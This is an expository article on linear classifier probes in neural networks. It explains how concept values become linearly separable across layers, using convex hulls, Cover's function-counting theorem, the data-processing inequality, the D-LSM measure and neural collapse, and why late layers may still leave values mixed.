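# Linear probes across the layers of a neural network: where concept values become separable and why late layers can still mix them

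## Layers, concept values and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of an already trained neural network to recover a property of the network's input, such as the shape in a picture or the sentiment of a sentence. They train a separate probe on each layer and compare the probes' accuracy to see at which layers a flat boundary can separate the property's values and at which layers the values remain mixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The critical review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces much the same idea in language research to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties of words from vectors representing those words.

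### Activations as points

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to turn the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activations for that input. If a layer produced only two numbers, one could plot each input as a point on graph paper. A layer of a large language model produces several thousand, so each input becomes a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance, direction and flat boundaries still make sense in it.

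A thousand inputs give a thousand points, which one can colour by a concept such as shape or sentiment. Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a hyperplane) has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other side. Linearly separable sets need not form clusters, which are groups whose members lie closer to one another than to the rest. For example, two long, thin, parallel stripes with a gap between them are separable, but most points in each stripe are much closer to some points in the other stripe than to the far end of their own.

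Papers often include a t-SNE plot beside their probe results. t-SNE is a method for drawing the cloud of points in two dimensions, designed to keep near neighbours close together. The plot can suggest clusters, but it doesn't show a hyperplane or count errors.

A layer's depth is its position between input and output. Llama-2-7b-chat, the language model in *Activations as Features* (2025), has 32 layers, so its eighth layer is at 25% depth. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) plot depth as a proportion because they compare several models with different numbers of layers.

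### Kinds of concept value

A concept is a property that a person can name, and its values are the settings it can take. The simplest concepts are binary, meaning they have two values. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses several binary tests, including whether the two clauses of a sentence are in inverted order. For a binary concept, a linear probe only has to find a single hyperplane to separate the two values.

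Concepts with more values come in several kinds, most of which appear in *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a widely used image set. It shows small white figures in every combination of five properties. Shape has three unordered values (square, ellipse, heart). Scale has six ordered values, and horizontal and vertical position have 32 each, also ordered. Orientation has 40 values and is cyclic, since a figure returns to its starting orientation after a full turn. Each combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Shape and scale are therefore independent in the full set, so a probe for shape can't do better than chance by reading scale instead.

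Concepts in language vary in the same way. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) covers unordered concepts (animals, countries, vehicles and plants), an ordered one (years), and days of the week, which tend to lie on a circle in a language model's activations. It compares ways of steering a model towards a concept by altering its activations. On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04 out of 2, and the best subspace method scored 1.59. Much of this gap comes from where the methods start, so it doesn't show that many-valued concepts need many directions. The subspace methods started from the concept's average activation, which the single-direction methods did not. The subspace methods' scores also changed little as the number of directions went from 1 to 16.

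### Training a probe

Suppose a network has been trained and someone has labelled a few thousand inputs with the values of a concept. These labels can differ from the ones the network learned to predict. In Belinkov's example, the network classifies the sentiment of a text and the probe predicts parts of speech.

The researcher first freezes the network's weights, then runs every labelled input through the network and saves the activations h at layer k. The main reason to save them is speed, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. With ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network but read the saved activations for 6,000 a second from disk.

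A stronger reason to freeze the network is to keep the probe's training from changing layer k. A probe learns by calculating how its error would change with each weight and adjusting the weights accordingly. If those adjustments extended to the network's weights, they would reshape the layer to suit the probe, and the results would partly reflect the probe's training. When Alain and Bengio used probes on a network that was still learning, they blocked the adjustments at the point where the probe joins the layer.

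Some layers are too wide to probe whole. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million numbers per picture, and one probe on such a layer would take up more storage than the entire network. Alain and Bengio therefore kept a random 1,000 numbers per layer, the same 1,000 for every image. They acknowledged that this favours narrow layers, since the sample covers a much larger share of a layer with about 4,000 numbers than of one with 426,320. For ResNet-50 they used pooling, which collapses each channel (a grid of responses to one learned pattern) to a single number, so a layer of 28 × 28 × 256 shrinks from 200,704 numbers to 256. Pooling can discard where in the picture something was, which doesn't harm a probe for shape but could make a probe for position useless.

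A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a study has to choose how to reduce them to one. Harada and Hamada keep only the last token's vector, the only one that can draw on the whole sentence in models of this type. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages the vectors of all tokens. This choice can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compared both methods on Llama-3-8B with probes for the concept of ambition. At layer 0, before the network has combined any words, probes on the last token's vector scored close to the 50% expected by chance, while probes on the average reached 87%. The average preserves information about the passage's vocabulary, which was evidently enough for the probes to reach that score. A high layer-0 score on averaged vectors therefore reflects the choice of words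 far more than the network's processing of them.

Next comes the fit. For a concept with K values the probe is

softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a table of weights with one row per value and b is a list of K constants. Row i gives value i a score, sᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. Two values tie where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0, which is the equation of a hyperplane, so every boundary between two values is flat. Training picks W and b to make the cross-entropy small: the average, over the training inputs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69 and one tenth costs 2.3.

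This fit is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. For one input, the cross-entropy equals log(Σ exp sⱼ) minus the score of the correct value. The first term is a convex function of the scores, the second is linear, and the scores are themselves linear in W and b. Given enough steps, probes trained on the same layer from different random weights therefore approach the same lowest loss, so a difference between layers is unlikely to be caused by the optimisation. Alain and Bengio were wary of probes with hidden layers partly because they would lose this convexity.

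Although the loss is convex, the fit minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes, so another hyperplane may make slightly fewer mistakes when the values overlap. When the values are perfectly separable, the loss has no minimum, because once a probe separates them, multiplying all its weights by ten lowers the loss further. Practitioners therefore stop early or penalise large weights. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, for instance, makes 15 passes over the data and keeps the probe from the pass that did best on a separate validation set.

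Researchers score a probe on inputs held out of its training, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out inputs whose value the probe predicts correctly. When data are scarce, researchers rotate which inputs they hold out. Harada and Hamada had only 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, so at each layer they trained on 59, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 60. Random guessing would score 20%, and a single statement changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so small bumps in their curves deserve little weight.

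Repeating the procedure at every layer gives the layer profile, the curve of probe accuracy against depth. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* summarises the profile with a few numbers, including the depth of the peak and the centre of mass, which is the average layer position weighted by accuracy. The centre of mass can be misleading because a perfectly flat profile puts it at 50% depth, the same as a profile with a hump in the middle.

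*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes probes as measuring how easy a property is to decode, whereas ordinary classifiers are built to make good predictions. Linear probes suit this purpose because they are small and so less able to learn the task themselves. They also fit the widespread hope, stated in *Activations as Features*, that networks represent concepts as directions. As Belinkov points out, a probe's score still depends on the choice of probe and probing data as well as on the network, so an accuracy of, say, 87.8% cannot be judged high or low without a baseline.

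### Three values on a line

How a researcher codes the values also matters. For example, suppose a layer produces a single number x, and a concept has three ordered values, small, medium and large, at x = 1, 2 and 3.

A yes/no probe for "is it medium?" computes a score, wx + b, and outputs yes when the score is positive. Because the score changes at a constant rate, its value at 2 is halfway between its values at 1 and 3. If the probe correctly gives 1 and 3 negative scores, it gives 2 a negative score as well, so no choice of w and b classifies all three correctly. The best possible result is two out of three, which a probe that always outputs no also achieves.

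Now fit one three-way probe to the same three points, with the scores 0, x − 1.5 and 2x − 4.

| x | Small: 0 | Medium: x − 1.5 | Large: 2x − 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | small |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | medium |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | large |

The three-way probe classifies all three values correctly, with boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5. Medium only needs the highest score between those boundaries, whereas the yes/no probe had to find a single cut with medium alone on one side. From the same activations, a researcher using the yes/no probe would report that medium is mixed with the other values, while one using the three-way probe would report perfect separability.

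Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in *Multiclass*, a lecture at New York University, give a two-dimensional example. Their classifier for "class 2 vs rest" labels every point "not 2", but three linear scores classify the same points correctly when each point is assigned to the class with the highest score, so linear functions as such are not the cause of the failure. They add that in experiments by Rifkin and Klautau, separate yes/no classifiers did about as well as jointly trained ones when the highest score decided the class. Those experiments used classifiers with curved boundaries, so they are weak evidence that the same holds for linear probes.

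Choosing the value with the highest of three scores can still fail if the scores are fitted with the wrong method. Suppose we code each value as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" and fit a straight line to its codes by least squares. The line for small falls, the line for large rises, and the line for medium is flat at one third. All three meet at x = 2, and everywhere else the line for small or large is highest. Statisticians call this failure masking, and Breheny's lecture notes on statistical modelling show it with three groups of points. Softmax with cross-entropy avoids it in this example.

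If medium lies slightly off the line, in a second dimension, the yes/no probe works because a straight cut can separate medium from the other values. The same is true for each of seven days spaced around a circle. Real layers have so many dimensions that the averages of three values will rarely fall exactly on a line. But if they are only slightly off a line, the gap is narrow, and the ordinary scatter of inputs within each value can fill it. So when comparing layer profiles for an ordered concept, it matters whether the accuracies come from one probe with K answers or from K yes/no probes.

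### Two meanings of "entangled"

Many papers call concepts or their values "entangled", a word that covers two different situations. In one, the values of a single concept overlap. For example, the points for "square" and "ellipse" occupy the same region, and no linear classifier can separate them without substantial error. A plainer term for this is "mixed values", and it usually shows up as low probe accuracy.

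Two concepts can also share directions. The row of weights that a probe learns for a value is a direction in activation space, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses these weights to study how concepts relate to one another. Most probing studies discard this information once they have the accuracy. Appapogu and colleagues propose a related standard, that the representation of a concept be exclusive, so that nothing unrelated to the concept can be extracted from it.

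Two concepts can share part of a direction even when the values of each are fully separable. Imagine a layer with two numbers, where the sign of the first gives the shape and the sign of their sum gives the size. If no points lie on the boundaries, a probe for shape and a probe for size can both reach 100% accuracy. But their directions are only 45 degrees apart, so pushing the activations far enough along the size direction will also change the shape reading. Conversely, a concept's direction may be at right angles to that of every other concept while its own values still overlap along it. Probe accuracy relates directly to overlap within one concept, which is the main subject here. Shared directions matter where they help explain that overlap.

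## What mathematics says about linear separability

### Convex hulls

Whether a hyperplane can divide two sets of points depends on their convex hulls. The convex hull of a set contains every weighted average of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) defines two sets as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not intersect. For finite sets, this is equivalent to having a separating hyperplane.

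For one half of the proof, suppose a linear score w·x + b is positive on every point of A and negative on every point of B. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so it is positive throughout A's hull and negative throughout B's, and the hulls can't share a point. For the other half, suppose the hulls don't meet, and let p in A's hull and q in B's hull be the closest pair of points. The hyperplane that cuts the segment from p to q in half at right angles separates the sets. If a point of A's hull lay on or beyond it, the hull would also contain the segment from p to that point, and points on that segment near p would be closer to q than p is. The same argument works for B.

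A single shared point therefore proves that no linear classifier can be perfect. In the earlier example of three sizes on a line, medium is at 2, the average of small (1) and large (3), so it lies in the hull of the other two. Ben-Shaul and Dekel's test data include two concentric circles, which no line can separate because the inner circle lies inside the hull of the outer one. A curve separates them perfectly, so Ben-Shaul and Dekel object that linear probes miss a real kind of separation. That is true, but a classifier's output layer is also linear, so it can't separate values that only a curve divides.

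### Cover's count

With n points and two possible labels there are 2ⁿ labellings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a theorem that gives the number of these a hyperplane can separate. The points must be in general position, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (in the plane, no three on a line). For n such points in d dimensions, the number is

2·Σ(k=0..d) C(n−1, k),

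where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. An earlier report, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, already has the count and traces the method of proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the existing points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift either way puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the labellings that yield two are as numerous as the separable labellings in one dimension fewer. Writing L(n, d) for the count, this gives L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1), and repeating the step produces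 the sum. (Orhan counts only hyperplanes through the origin. A probe's constant b acts as one more dimension, so his N is d + 1 here.)

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The recursion also gives 14, by adding the separable labellings of three points in the plane (all 8) to those of three points on a line (6 of 8). The other two labellings on the line give the middle point a different label from both ends, as the yes/no probe for medium does.

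### XOR and the product coordinate

Let the four points be the corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Two labellings give every corner the same label, eight single out one corner, and four split the square into two opposite sides. A straight line can produce any of these 14. In the remaining two, each corner shares its label only with the one diagonally opposite. One of these is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is "yes" when exactly one coordinate is 1, and the other is its reverse. The hulls of the two diagonal pairs are the diagonals of the square, which cross at (½, ½), so no line can separate the pairs.

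A third coordinate, the product x₁x₂, solves the problem.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a linear function of the three coordinates, and thresholding it at ½ classifies all four corners correctly. The product moves one corner out of the plane of the other three, so the points are in general position in three dimensions. The count of linearly separable labelings is then 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

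Cover treats this as a general method. If one adds products of the coordinates as new coordinates, a hyperplane in the larger space corresponds to a curved surface in the original one, and the same count applies. The number of terms grows quickly, and a layer with 1,000 numbers has 501,501 terms of degree two or less, including the constant. A linear probe can't form products, but a network can compute the ones required. On these four corners, for instance, a single unit can compute x₁x₂ by taking x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replacing negative results with zero.

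### Few points in thousands of dimensions

When n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling of points in general position is separable. At n = 2(d + 1), exactly half are. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls sharply around that number. For a layer with 4,096 numbers, about 98% of labellings are separable at 8,000 points, 50% at 8,194 and 1% at 8,400.

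Cover also explains the threshold with coin tosses. Suppose one adds randomly placed points with random labels until no hyperplane can separate the two classes. The number of points separated before the failure has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d + 1 heads, which averages 2(d + 1). He therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

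Almost any labelling of a few hundred inputs, even one assigned by coin toss, is thus separable in a layer with thousands of numbers. Harada and Hamada use 60 personality statements, far fewer than the threshold for such a layer. A perfect fit to the training inputs is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

Cover also studied new points, calling one ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it on either side. With random labels and no more training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. In high dimensions, his formula shows that almost all new points are still ambiguous at two training points per dimension, and a third are at four per dimension. He left out the clustering of real categories, which makes new points easier to classify, so these figures describe what the geometry alone guarantees.

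The count also requires the points to be in general position, and real activations may not be. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to points that lie on lower-dimensional structures. If the structure consists of several flat pieces, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans, however many numbers the layer produces. For example, if a layer produces 4,096 numbers but its activations vary only within a flat 50-dimensional space, its capacity is about 100 points. A curved structure can have a higher capacity than a flat one of the same dimension because it spreads over more directions. So for a probe, the number of directions in which the activations vary matters more than the layer's width. The count also doesn't depend on the width of the gap between the two classes, so a little random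 scatter can make a labelling separable by a gap too thin to hold for new inputs.

### Information can only shrink

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, although each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and receives nothing else. Write V for the concept value and hₖ for the activations at layer k. The mutual information I(V; hₖ) is the number of bits by which knowing hₖ reduces the uncertainty about V. The data-processing inequality states that

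I(V; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(V; hₖ).

Anything that can be computed from hₖ₊₁ can also be computed from hₖ by running the next layer first. The best possible classifier of any kind therefore can't be more accurate on hₖ₊₁ than on hₖ.

Alain and Bengio took this apparent conflict as the starting point for their probes. They consider a network that detects lions in photographs. The answer is at most one bit, and the pixels already contain whatever part of it is available. They compare a lion photograph with a page of the computer code that stores it. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, in the XOR example, the coordinates determine the label completely both before and after adding the product, so the information is one bit in both cases if the four corners are equally common. But adding the product raises the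 best linear accuracy from 75% to 100%.

If a layer gives two inputs identical activations, their activations will be identical at every later layer too. So if a probe for shape scores 60% at layer 5 and 95% at layer 20, the information that the later probe uses was already present at layer 5, in a form that the earlier probe couldn't use. A fall in accuracy with depth is harder to interpret, because the network may have discarded the information or only rearranged it so that a hyperplane no longer separates the values as well.

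The inequality only applies when hₖ includes everything that reaches the next layer. In a language model, the last token's vector can gain information about a sentence from one layer to the next because the model copies it from other tokens' vectors, but the information in all the vectors together can't increase. The inequality also doesn't apply to probes on pooled activations or a random sample of them, since these leave out part of what reaches the next layer.

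### Affine maps and nonlinear steps

A typical layer first applies an affine map, x → Mx + b, and then a nonlinear function to each resulting number. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that the affine map leaves linear separability unchanged if it is injective, meaning it never sends two different points to the same point.

The proof matches each hyperplane before the map with one after it. Take any linear score w·x + c on the original points. When the map is injective, one can find a v with Mᵀv = w, and then

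v·(Mx + b) + (c − v·b) = w·x + c,

so every input keeps exactly the score it had. In the other direction, any linear score computed after the map is also a linear function of the original x. The best linear accuracy is therefore the same on both sides, even when it is below 100%.

The second direction holds even when the map isn't injective, so a map that discards dimensions can lose separability but can't create it. Any gain must come from a nonlinear step. Alain and Bengio saw a sign of this in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. Probe error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

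A ReLU can make medium linearly separable from small and large. Let x be 1, 2 and 3 for the three sizes. An affine map can turn x into the pair (x − 2, 2 − x), which still lies on a line and always sums to zero. After the ReLU, small becomes (0, 1), medium (0, 0) and large (1, 0). The sums are now 1, 0 and 1, so a single threshold on the sum separates medium from the other two. But a ReLU applied to x − 4 turns all three sizes into zero, so no later layer can separate them from that output.

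### D-LSM, a directional measure

A yes/no verdict on separability doesn't show how close two sets are to being separable. Wei and colleagues therefore define the directional linear separability measure (D-LSM). For a target set A and a competing set B,

s(A, B) = 1 − (1/|A|) · min |B ∩ H|,

where |A| is the number of points in A and the minimum is over all half-spaces H that contain every point of A. (A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself.) One slides and tilts the boundary while keeping all of A inside, counts the fewest points of B that remain inside with it, and divides by the size of A. A value of 1 means that the sets are separable. The value is negative when the intruders outnumber A.

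The measure is directional because swapping the sets can change the score. With medium as the target, any half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3, so there is one intruder for one target point and s = 0. With small and large as the target, medium is the only intruder for two target points, so s = 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that D-LSM never exceeds the best linear accuracy and equals it only when the sets are separable. Because the boundary must keep every target point, one mislabelled input deep inside B can lower the score sharply while barely changing a probe's accuracy.

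D-LSM is also unchanged by injective affine maps, so Wei and colleagues studied the nonlinear step, covering ReLU and two similar but smoother functions, GELU and SiLU. GELU multiplies a number t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For each function, they derive limits on how far it can move a number and use them to calculate a certificate before applying the function. The certificate sets a cutoff along a chosen direction that no target point can end up beyond. Any competing point guaranteed to end up past the cutoff will therefore be excluded. If all the previously excluded points are guaranteed to end up past it, D-LSM rises by at least the number of newly excluded points divided by |A|.

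The certificates were tested on two-dimensional data with a starting D-LSM of 0.6, using 18,360 combinations of data, function, scale and shift. The certificate's condition held in 8,202 of them, and the actual gain was never below the guaranteed one. For ReLU, the certificates identified every newly excluded point along the chosen direction. For GELU they identified only 9% to 26%, depending on the data, and for SiLU 7% to 17%, so a missing certificate is weak evidence about what the function will do. Separability fell in about 18% of the settings for ReLU, 4% for GELU and 3% for SiLU. In two thirds of the ReLU settings where it fell, the shift was so negative that every point became zero.

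They then measured a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They had trained it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Each of its 12 blocks contains an affine map that quadruples the number of dimensions from 19,200 to 76,800, followed by GELU. For each class, they searched for a hyperplane that perfectly separated its training images from those of the other 199 classes. The table gives the number of classes for which they found one at the end of training.

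| Block | Before the affine map | After the affine map | After GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 177 |
| 2 | 72 | 173 | 177 |
| 3 | 171 | 177 | 177 |
| 4 to 12 | 177 | 177 | 177 |

The affine maps were all injective, so the true numbers before and after each map are equal. The difference between 72 and 173 in the second block therefore comes entirely from the search, which ran for a fixed 300 passes over the data and did better in the wider space. When Wei and colleagues calculated where the affine map sends each hyperplane instead of searching again, only 84 of 7.2 billion point-by-point comparisons changed. Layer profiles in general can mislead in the same way, because a probe that stops early can show a large difference between two layers whose exact separability is the same.

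The jump at the first GELU, from 7 to 177 classes, is also hard to interpret. A failed search doesn't prove that no separating hyperplane exists, so some of the 170 added classes may have been separable already. By Cover's count, the threshold for random labels in 76,800 dimensions is 153,602 points, well above the 100,000 images, so if the activations after GELU vary in all those dimensions, a hyperplane could separate almost any labelling of the images. Before GELU the activations span at most 19,200 dimensions, where the threshold is 38,402. Such a jump could therefore occur without the network having learned anything about the classes. The untrained network also had one, from 0 to an average of 65 classes in the first block.

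For the other 23 classes, the best hyperplane wrongly included between one and four images. These counts were identical after GELU in all 12 blocks, at two stages of training and in all five repetitions of the search. A likely explanation is that some images appear in the data under two different classes, since identical images have identical activations at every layer. Twenty such pairs would account for all 40 wrongly included images. A network that misclassifies one image from each pair would also make 20 errors in 100,000, which matches the reported training accuracy of 99.98%. This is an inference from the published figures, but if it is right, no layer of any network could separate those classes.

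### Overlapping clouds

Concept values usually overlap more than this, and one standard case shows how distance and spread determine the best accuracy. Suppose that the activations for two equally common values form Gaussian clouds, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction. The best classifier picks the value whose density is higher at the point h. The logarithm of each density contains the same quadratic term in h, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is linear:

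w·h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

with the boundary, where this score is zero, passing through the midpoint between the means. No curved boundary can do better in this case.

To find the accuracy, define the distance between the means in units of spread by

Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂).

Within each cloud the score w·h is normally distributed with variance wᵀΣw = Δ², so its standard deviation is Δ. Its averages for the two values differ by w·(μ₁ − μ₂), which is also Δ². Dividing by the standard deviation puts the averages Δ standard deviations apart, with the cut halfway between them. A point is on the correct side unless it strays more than Δ/2 standard deviations towards the other cloud, so

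best accuracy = Φ(Δ/2).

This gives an accuracy of 69% for Δ = 1, 84% for Δ = 2 and 93% for Δ = 3. Accuracy reaches 99% at a Δ of about 4.7. It never reaches 100%, because Gaussian clouds extend without limit, but a small sample from them may well be separable.

Weak differences add up across dimensions. If 100 numbers vary independently and the means differ by only 0.3 standard deviations in each, the best accuracy from any one number is 56%. Using all 100 gives Δ = 0.3 × √100 = 3 and raises the best accuracy to 93%. A map that keeps only 25 of them reduces Δ to 1.5 and the best accuracy to 77%, while an injective affine map leaves both unchanged. Training can raise Δ by moving the means apart or by shrinking the spread, as in neural collapse, where the activations of each output class contract towards a point. Interference from other features stored along overlapping directions (superposition)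 can widen the spread and lower Δ.

The formula does not apply when the spreads differ. For example, two clouds in 100 dimensions can have the same centre but different standard deviations, 1 in every direction for one and 2 for the other. Typical points lie about 10 units from the centre in the narrow cloud and about 20 in the wide one, so a sphere with a radius between those distances separates the clouds almost perfectly, while the best hyperplane classifies only 58% of points correctly.

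## Explanations of why late layers can leave values mixed

A probe with correct labels and plenty of data can still confuse the values of a concept near the end of a network. There are five common explanations. The network may never have learned the value, or it may have learned the value and then discarded it. It may store the value along a curve or as a combination of other features. Other features may interfere with the probe's reading of the value. In a language model, the last layers may also replace the value with information used to predict the next token. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each implies different results for another probe, layer or training task.

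### Values the network never learned

Training changes a network's weights only in ways that lower its error on the training data. If every training picture shows its object upright, or if orientation varies but the labels don't depend on it, training doesn't favour weights that distinguish upright from inverted objects. The pixels still contain the orientation, but no layer has learned the nonlinear steps that would make it separable. A probe should then do about as well as on the same architecture with random weights, which can be far above chance, as in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network.

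Networks often separate values that their training labels don't distinguish. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog". They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on only the five merged labels. They then reduced the last-layer activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, split each pair into two clusters and trained a linear probe on the full activations to predict the cluster. The probe assigned more than 93% of test images to the correct original class, close to the accuracy of the same network trained on all ten classes. Because the clusters were unlabeled, the researchers tried the possible matchings between clusters and classes and kept the best one, but there are far too few matchings to produce such a high score by chance.

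The choice of pairs probably explains much of this. An airplane and a dog share few features that set them apart from the other pairs, so the network has to recognise each separately before it can give them the same label. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a small network trained on four Gaussian clouds with two labels. After training, points from different clouds with the same label are much further apart in the hidden layer than points from the same cloud.

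The result changes when the merged classes resemble each other. CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, has 20 official groups of five similar classes. When Yang and colleagues trained on these groups, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. Classes in random groups of five separated much better. This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which don't give an error rate, but it suggests that working out a label can require a value that the label omits.

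If the network never learned a value, probes should be no more accurate at any layer than they are on a network with random weights. The clearest test is to retrain the same architecture with that value as the label, which should make the value separable. Image sets such as Trifeature, where shape, colour and texture vary independently, let researchers change the label without changing the images.

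### Values the network discarded

Training rewards a classifier for separating the output classes, and differences within a class don't help with that. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last layer can lose most of these differences. They trained 480 image classifiers, with three types of architecture and seven image sets, and continued after the training error reached zero. The loss can still fall then because the network can become more confident in answers that are already correct.

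They called the result neural collapse and measured four parts of it on the training images. The activations of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C−1), which is the widest equal separation possible. The weights of the output layer line up with the class means. The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

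In the limit, every training image of a class sits exactly at its class mean, and one can work out what a probe could read. Let m_c be the mean of class c, measured from the common centre and scaled to length 1. To separate a group of g classes from the rest, use the sum of the group's means as the probe's weights:

w = Σ m_c, summed over the classes in the group.

A class inside the group scores

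1 − (g−1)/(C−1) = (C−g)/(C−1),

which is positive, and a class outside it scores −g/(C−1), which is negative. For the four vehicles in CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), the scores are 0.67 for vehicles and −0.44 for animals. But the same recipe works for any of the 1,022 groups that one can form from ten classes, however arbitrary. High last-layer accuracy on a concept made up of whole classes is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept as such.

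Affinely independent class means are enough, even without equal angles. Affine independence means that no class mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to one. Appending a 1 to each mean μ_c then gives C linearly independent vectors, so the equations w·μ_c + b = t_c have a solution for any targets t_c. Setting t_c to +1 for the group and −1 for the rest gives the probe. Affine independence requires at least C − 1 dimensions.

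A value that varies within a class is lost in this limit. All images in the class have the same activations, so any probe, linear or not, must give them all the same answer. The best it can do is choose the most common value in each class, with accuracy

Σ_c P(c) · max_v P(v | c).

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give the example of a network trained to sort ten types of image into two groups of five. If the representations of each group collapse to a single point, no classifier using them can identify the type of more than 20% of the images.

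Real networks don't fully reach this limit. Hui and colleagues trained networks on five image sets and found that the spread within classes often nearly vanished on training images, but never on test images. Researchers score probes on held-out images, so the 20% ceiling doesn't strictly apply to those scores.

Even on training images, the tiny spread left within a class can preserve a value. The best possible accuracy in separating two Gaussian clouds is Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between their means divided by their scatter, so accuracy does not fall if both shrink in proportion. Suppose two subclasses lie 0.01 apart with a scatter of 0.002, while the nearest other class is 10 units away. The class looks collapsed, but Δ is 5 and a linear probe can reach 99%. Yang and colleagues' network showed a similar pattern. It had the usual signs of collapse into five points, yet the original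 classes remained distinct within them, even after 1,000 passes through the data. A probe needs very large weights to separate subclasses this close together, so it may miss the difference if it stops training early or penalises large weights.

Hui and colleagues had less success with a similar test. They trained a network to tell animals from objects, then tried to recover eight original classes. Linear probes did much worse than retraining the whole network, so the researchers reported only the retraining results. In those results, networks with more collapse scored lower. The two tests may have differed because of how the classes were grouped, since a cat and a horse have more in common than an airplane and a dog.

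The loss itself puts little pressure on the network to finish discarding a value. Let U be the table of output weights, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, coded as a 1 and zeros. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the last-layer activations is

Uᵀ(p − y).

The entries of p − y sum to zero, so with ten classes this gradient is confined to at most nine directions. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 numbers, which leaves 503 directions in which a value can vary without affecting the output. If training removes the value from those directions, the cause must be something other than this gradient, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Papyan and colleagues used in all their training.

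Residual connections make it easier for a value to survive. A block with such a connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ).

If a residual block adds nothing along a direction w, then w·hₖ₊₁ = w·hₖ and the value passes through unchanged, so the block has to learn to subtract the value to remove it. Yang and colleagues found that the original classes were preserved in ResNet and DenseNet, which have connections that carry earlier activations forward, but not in VGG, which has none. The architectures also differ in other ways, so this result only suggests that the connections are responsible.

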